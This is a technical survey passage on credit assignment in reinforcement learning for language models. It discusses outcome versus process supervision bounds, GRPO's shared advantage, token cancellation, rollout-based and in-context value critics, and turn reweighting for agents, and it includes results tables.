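Some common measures can also miss a failure entirely. In the VeXact team's GRPO run with recomputation, two standard estimates of the KL divergence between the current and old policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward fell by more than half. Recomputation takes both sets of probabilities from the training program, so these estimates cannot detect differences between that program's probabilities and the sampling program's. With bypass, which uses the probabilities recorded during sampling, both estimates rose noticeably, but the loss showed no comparable spike as the reward fell.

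## February 2025 to November 2026: credit assignment across tokens

Matching the sampling and training programs made training stable, but it did not make one score per response more informative. On fresh samples, the update that score gives each token is right on average but noisy in any single case. From February 2025, theorists worked out how much more data training needs when steps are not scored individually. In 2026, several teams measured which tokens a single score ends up rewarding, and tried to score tokens or steps separately.

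### The price of a final score

Outcome supervision scores the finished response, while process supervision scores every step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that under certain conditions outcome supervision does not need far more data than process supervision on long tasks, contrary to the usual view at the time.

They start from $n$ recorded attempts at a task with $H$ steps. Each step earns some reward, but the record holds only the total. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. If attempts with steps A and C earn 1 and attempts with steps B and C earn 0, for example, A must be worth 1 more than B. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in a policy's expected reward is at most about

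$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of policy $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its value under the fitted rewards, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions considered. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ reaches some state and takes some action there more often than the policy that collected the data. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data, so the amount of data needed grows polynomially rather than exponentially.

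The fitted rewards could contain errors that cancel in the totals, such as one step rated 0.3 too high and a later one 0.3 too low. The proof shows why these errors do little harm. When many attempts pass through the same state, they combine different beginnings with different endings, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. The errors cancel in every combination only if all the beginnings are off by the same amount and all the endings are off by the opposite amount, and then the totals are right for a new policy too.

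Ren and Xie (2026) showed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when each of $H$ steps can earn up to 1, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ with only final scores takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, up to logarithmic factors. This is $H$ times as many as with step scores. Their hardest case has a single state per step and two possible actions, so the extra factor comes entirely from merging $H$ rewards into one number.

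### Why the theorem does not make GRPO efficient

The theorem assumes that step rewards add up to the total, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that $C$ is small. The last assumption, which concerns coverage, is the hardest to meet for language models. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, so data from one route help with the others. Two different prefixes are never the same state for a language model, because its state includes every token so far. Jia and colleagues note in their discussion of DPO, a related training method, that the last state contains the whole response, so coverage of states becomes coverage of whole responses.

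$C$ is then the largest importance ratio of any response, which was about 21,000 in the earlier example of 1,000 tokens that had each become 1% more probable. The bound would require at least 21,000 times as much data as for an unchanged policy. The theorem still holds, but $C$ can now grow exponentially with response length.

The theorem also describes a different algorithm from GRPO, which fits no step rewards and copies the total reward to every token. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms, because the data contain enough information. GRPO may well leave some of that information unused.

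A learner that collects its own data can also learn from final scores alone. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that does this with a number of samples that grows with $H^3$, provided that one distribution over states and actions covers everything the candidate policies might do. But final scores can be uninformative even when a response is short. The paper also constructs a two-step problem with a $d$-dimensional reward function, where learning from final scores requires a number of samples exponential in $d$, while existing methods with step scores need only about $d^2$.

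### When every step must be right

A calculation often fails if any step is wrong, so its score behaves like a product of step scores rather than a sum. For example, a random attempt at a lock with 20 up-or-down switches succeeds about once in a million tries, and every failure scores 0 no matter how many switches were right. If each switch were scored separately, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

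Ren and Xie proved that this difference is unavoidable. For tasks that require every step to succeed, no method can guarantee an expected reward within 1/8 of the best from fewer than about $2^{H-2}$ recorded attempts, which is 262,144 for 20 steps. Coverage is good in their example, with $C$ at most 2, so the exponential growth in the number of attempts comes from the product.

A pre-trained model does not set its switches at random, however. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, 12% of its responses succeed, and a group of 16 will usually contain both successes and failures. At 50% per step, about one response in a million succeeds, the same as with random switches. The lower bound therefore matters most on problems the model almost never solves, where every response in a group scores 0 and the model learns nothing from GRPO.

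*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller gap for training a verifier. If no step is redundant, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about $n/\ln n$ for $n$ steps, or 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The paper calls 6.7 a measurement, but it is exactly the value the formula gives, so it adds little independent support for the formula.

### Fading information about early steps

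Another limit is that early steps can be harder to judge from the final outcome than late ones. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step, and succeeds if it ends on track. With one step left, an on-track solution succeeds 95% of the time and an off-track one 5%. With 20 steps left, the rates are 56% and 44%. Telling the two apart by their outcomes then takes on the order of 70 responses, and with 60 steps left, about 300,000.

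Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proved a general version. To decide between two hypotheses about step $t$ from final results alone, with a total error of at most $\epsilon$, one needs at least

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

responses, when the denominator is at most 1. $\Delta^2$ measures how differently the solution stands right after step $t$ under the two hypotheses, and $\eta$ is the largest share of that difference that survives each later step. In the example, $\eta$ is 0.81. With $\eta$ = 0.9 and $\Delta^2$ = 0.1, a million responses are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end, and with $\eta$ = 0.7 only about 32. More responses to the same prompt help little if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones.

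Emadi concludes that distant steps need their own checks. By this reasoning, a critic that predicts almost the same reward after every early prefix is as good as the data allow. Emadi also says the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not apply to this setting, because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

But the information fades because the step's effect on the result fades. With 60 steps left in the example, being on track raises the chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points, so a policy that never learns about that one step loses little reward. The limit matters more when thousands of small effects add up, or when developers want every step to be valid, not just the answer. If later mistakes usually ruin a response anyway, they hide the effect of an early mistake. The limit can then loosen during training, because the early mistake's effect becomes easier to detect as the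 policy makes fewer later mistakes.

### One weight per response

These results concern what any method could learn from final scores. For GRPO in particular, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out what the shared advantage does to the gradient. They leave out clipping and the division by standard deviation. Because every token in a response has the same advantage, it factors out of the sum over tokens:

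$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\psi_i,\qquad \psi_i=\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Each response contributes one direction, $\psi_i$, which would make the whole response more probable, and one number that sets its sign and size. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $k$ right responses out of $G$, this simplifies further:

$$\hat g=\frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)\big(\bar\psi_{\text{right}}-\bar\psi_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

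The update is the difference between the average direction of the right responses and that of the wrong ones, multiplied by a factor that is 0.1875 when 4 of 16 responses are right.

Mishra and colleagues call the shared advantage a credit assignment failure because it gives filler and the decisive step the same weight. In their derivation, they describe the underlying estimate as unbiased but high in variance, so the problem is noise. GRPO also subtracts the same baseline at every turn of a task with intermediate rewards, which they treat as a bias. This makes the individual advantages wrong but leaves the average gradient unchanged, because rewards already earned cannot depend on the next token and so act as a baseline.

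Mishra and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths and compared the responses' contributions to the gradient. For groups of two, four and eight responses, the contributions had an effective rank of about 2, meaning that they varied mainly along two directions. The researchers infer that each update moves the model in only about two directions. For a single prompt, however, the contributions always add up to one vector, and separate advantages for each token would not change that. The model also learned faster with larger groups, despite the similar rank.

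### Cancellation between right and wrong responses

The difference between the two averages already contains a form of token-level credit, because anything that right and wrong responses share cancels out. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases an explanation of GRPO on this.

Suppose two of four responses to a maths problem are right. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. To keep the example simple, assume that each phrase has its own direction in the weights and that every occurrence pushes equally hard:

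| Phrase | Right 1 | Right 2 | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 | Total | Total from right responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let x be" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| "square both sides" | 1 | 1 | −1 | absent | 1 | 2 |
| "check each root" | 1 | 1 | absent | absent | 2 | 2 |
| "drop the minus sign" | absent | absent | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

GRPO leaves the shared opening alone and reinforces the check that only the right responses made. Training on the right responses alone reinforces both equally. In general, if $m_{i,u}$ is how strongly response $i$ pushes along direction $u$, and $\bar m_u$ is the group's average, then

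$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,m_{i,u}=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,(m_{i,u}-\bar m_u)$$

because the advantages add up to zero. The sum is large only if the direction is more common in right responses than in wrong ones, or the reverse.

The baseline has this effect on individual tokens. Training only on right responses amounts to REINFORCE without a baseline, and for any one problem the average update points in the same direction as it would with one. If "Let x be" is one of several equally good openings, the others also appear in right responses, and training on those makes "Let x be" less likely. The 2 in the last column for "Let x be" would therefore average out over many groups without a baseline, but it largely cancels within a single group when there is one.

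Irrelevant phrases can also get credit by chance when groups are small. If each of 1,000 irrelevant phrases has a one-half probability of appearing in any response, then in a group of two right and two wrong responses, about 62 of them will appear in both right responses and neither wrong one. With 16 responses, half of them right, the expected number that appear in every right response and no wrong one is about 0.02.

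### Token flipping

Cheng and colleagues found the effect by measuring how each token's probability changed in one GRPO update. They used three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights. They computed the probabilities before and after the update with the training program, so that training-inference mismatch could not distort the comparison. Nearly half of the tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage. The proportions of tokens that rose and fell in probability were almost the same in correct and incorrect responses. When the researchers updated only on correct responses, far fewer tokens moved the wrong way.

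All tokens share the same weights, so updating one token also changes the probabilities of others. To first order, the change in a token's log-probability is the effect of its own update plus the effects of all the other tokens' updates in the batch, each weighted by the overlap between the two tokens' gradients. For the model's output layer, Cheng and colleagues showed that this overlap depends on how similar the contexts are and, for two occurrences of the same token with probabilities $p$ and $q$, on $(1-p)(1-q)$. That factor is 0.49 when both probabilities are 0.3 and 0.0001 when both are 0.99. The gradients of different tokens usually overlap very little, so a token is affected mostly by other uncertain occurrences of itself, including those in responses with the opposite advantage.

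To test this, they removed selected tokens from an update and measured how a given token's probability changed. Uncertain occurrences of the same token had been raising that probability in about 75% of cases, and random tokens in about 50%. They used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual type of optimiser, depends almost only on the signs of the gradient. The results support the mechanism, but under a different optimiser from the one used in normal training.

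Flipping alone could just be interference. To find out whether it helps, Cheng and colleagues estimated the value of sampled tokens by letting the policy finish the response 256 times from just before each token and 256 times from just after it. Tokens that GRPO made more probable had a higher average value than those it made less probable, in both right and wrong responses. The gap is in the thousandths, and the estimate for a single token can easily be off by 0.04, so the gap shows up only when averaged over many tokens. It grew with batch size and with the number of responses per prompt. It shrank and sometimes reversed when nearly all the responses were right or nearly all were wrong.

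The comparison with training on correct responses alone supports the same conclusion. That training raised the probability of formatting and template tokens the most, and adding incorrect responses shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning.

If cancellation matters, breaking it should hurt. Training frameworks often split a batch at random for successive updates, which can separate the responses to one prompt. Cheng and colleagues kept them together, and separately waited until a batch contained enough right and wrong responses. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks, in percent:

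| Model | Ordinary batches | Prompts kept together | Right and wrong balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Putting right and wrong responses into separate updates made performance much worse. The ordinary run collapsed on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which explains part of the large gain on that model. Keeping prompts together and balancing both made the model more stable. Keeping prompts together is the cleaner test because it only reorders the data. Balancing discards some responses, so it requires more sampling per update.

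### Finishing a response several times

Cancellation compares whole responses that happen to share tokens. A more direct way to judge a step is to have the policy finish the response several times from that point and average the rewards, as an image-captioning method did for single words in 2016. The average just after the step minus the average just before it estimates the step's advantage. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) brought this method to language-model reasoning, using the averages in place of PPO's critic.

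The estimates are unbiased as long as the current policy generates the continuations, but they are noisy and require many extra tokens. At a success rate of 50%, an average over nine continuations is typically off by 0.17, which is more than most single steps change the success rate. For a response of 10,000 tokens split into 50 steps, nine continuations per step would add about 2.25 million tokens, or 225 times the length of the response.

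In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) points out another source of noise. Feeding a prefix's text back into a model does not restore the exact internal state in which sampling stopped, so restarts from the same prefix can differ. The problem is worse for agents, models that act over many turns through tools or web pages, because a fair comparison must also restore the files or pages as they were.

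### Scores for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step directly, which avoids the extra sampling during training. It must be trained on human labels, which are costly, or on continuations like VinePPO's. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage of a step under any policy is a sound step reward, but that using the chance of success after the step as the reward can lead to the wrong policy.

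Suppose a response starts with a 50% chance of success, stays there for ten steps, and then fails. If the reward for each step is the chance of success after it, this response's rewards total 5. Another response also starts at 50%, rises to 75%, and then gives the right answer, for a total of 1.75, so the policy would learn to stall. If the reward for each step is instead the change in that chance, the totals are −0.5 and 0.5, because the changes along a response always add up to its final reward minus its starting chance of success.

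Adding up judgments of whether each step is valid has a similar flaw. In Emadi's example, a 100-step solution whose steps are each right 99% of the time earns an average of 99 points out of 100, but is entirely right only 37% of the time. Multiplying the judgments would match the goal, but it would bring back the sparse signal that step scores were supposed to replace. A step scorer can also have systematic errors, which bias training as a flawed verifier does.

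Human step labels may not always be necessary. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reasons in writing about a solution and then predicts whether the solution is correct. If its predictions are accurate, and the result depends closely on which steps are valid, the written reasoning must contain information about the steps. This argument does not hold if the model can predict the result from a shortcut in its input, or if training does not make its predictions accurate.

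### Value models that read other responses

PPO's critic receives only the prefix it is evaluating, so it must estimate both the right answer and how the policy is likely to continue. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (November 2026), Manvi, Hong and colleagues gave the critic up to 31 other responses to the same prompt, together with their scores. This is legitimate because only training uses the critic.

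The critic's input must not include the rest of the response it is scoring, or that response's reward. A critic given the result predicts it after every token, so the prediction never changes and no token gets any credit. When Manvi and colleagues gave a critic this information, the training loss fell to zero and its predictions did not correlate with those of the critic without it.

The critic and the policy were both Qwen3-1.7B. When the critic could see the other responses, its error fell from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a response, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle, and from 0.05 to 0.02 at the end. These errors were measured on only 16 responses, using eight continuations at each point as the reference. The critic's prediction loss fell by roughly 10% each time the number of responses it saw doubled.

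They then trained the policy on 1,024 responses. As in the 2024 experiments, a lower $\lambda$ makes PPO rely more on the critic and less on the final reward. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda$ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 |
| PPO, critic with other responses, $\lambda$ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 |
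| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda$ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 |
| PPO, critic with other responses, $\lambda$ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 |

Relying on the ordinary critic's predictions hurts, as Ahmadian and colleagues found, but the same setting gives the best result by a wide margin with the better critic. This is good evidence that the critics' errors, not token-level credit itself, caused the earlier failures.

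The comparison somewhat favors the new critic, because it was trained beforehand on a large collection of scored responses that GRPO did not use, and it also took as input other scored responses to the prompts in the test. Manvi and colleagues computed its predictions once and kept them fixed. In a long training run, the policy's responses would drift away from those the critic was trained on, and the critic would need retraining to avoid a growing bias. Processing dozens of long responses at once also takes a lot of memory.

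### Refining the final score or replacing it

Finer credit assignment could help most on agent tasks, where a response can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup with an average of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an early tool call ruins such an attempt, GRPO penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the call itself.

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, compared two ways of using a dense signal, which can either replace the final score or redistribute it. To produce the signal, the model receives guidance during training from successful attempts at the same task, and actions that become more probable with this guidance count as better. Their method, TASPO, uses the signal only to redistribute GRPO's advantage among the turns. It multiplies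 the advantage at each turn by a positive weight, and the weights stay within a fixed range and average 1. For example, weights of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 turn an advantage of −1 into −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8. A useful action in a failed attempt therefore still gets a penalty, but a smaller one.

The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, in percent. The dense signal alone is an existing method, on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model to match its own guided predictions and ignores the final score:

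| Model | GRPO | Dense signal alone | TASPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.2 | 28.1 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 32.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1 | 14.1 | 66.5 |

The dense signal gives feedback on every token, but on its own it does far worse than one score per attempt because the guided model's preferred tokens do not always lead to success. It improves on GRPO when it is tied to the final score. The gains were much smaller in some other settings, where the 7B model improved by 1.2 points on question answering and 1.4 points on online shopping. Yang and colleagues gave TASPO and GRPO the same number of interactions and updates, but TASPO also needs a second scoring pass and a model to extract the guidance.

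Finer credit is preferable to uniform credit if the reduction in noise justifies the extra compute and any added bias. Sampling more responses also reduces noise, without adding bias, and GRPO can do this with no further machinery. That is a strong argument for uniform credit when responses are short or take little compute to generate, and the model solves a fair share of the problems. The argument weakens as responses get longer, because the number needed grows with length, and it fails when successes are so rare that most groups contain none. Even an accurate critic does not help with such groups unless it has learned to recognize progress from other problems. Zhang warns that critics, step scorers and judges are only proxies for a token's real effect until someone checks them against actual continuations.
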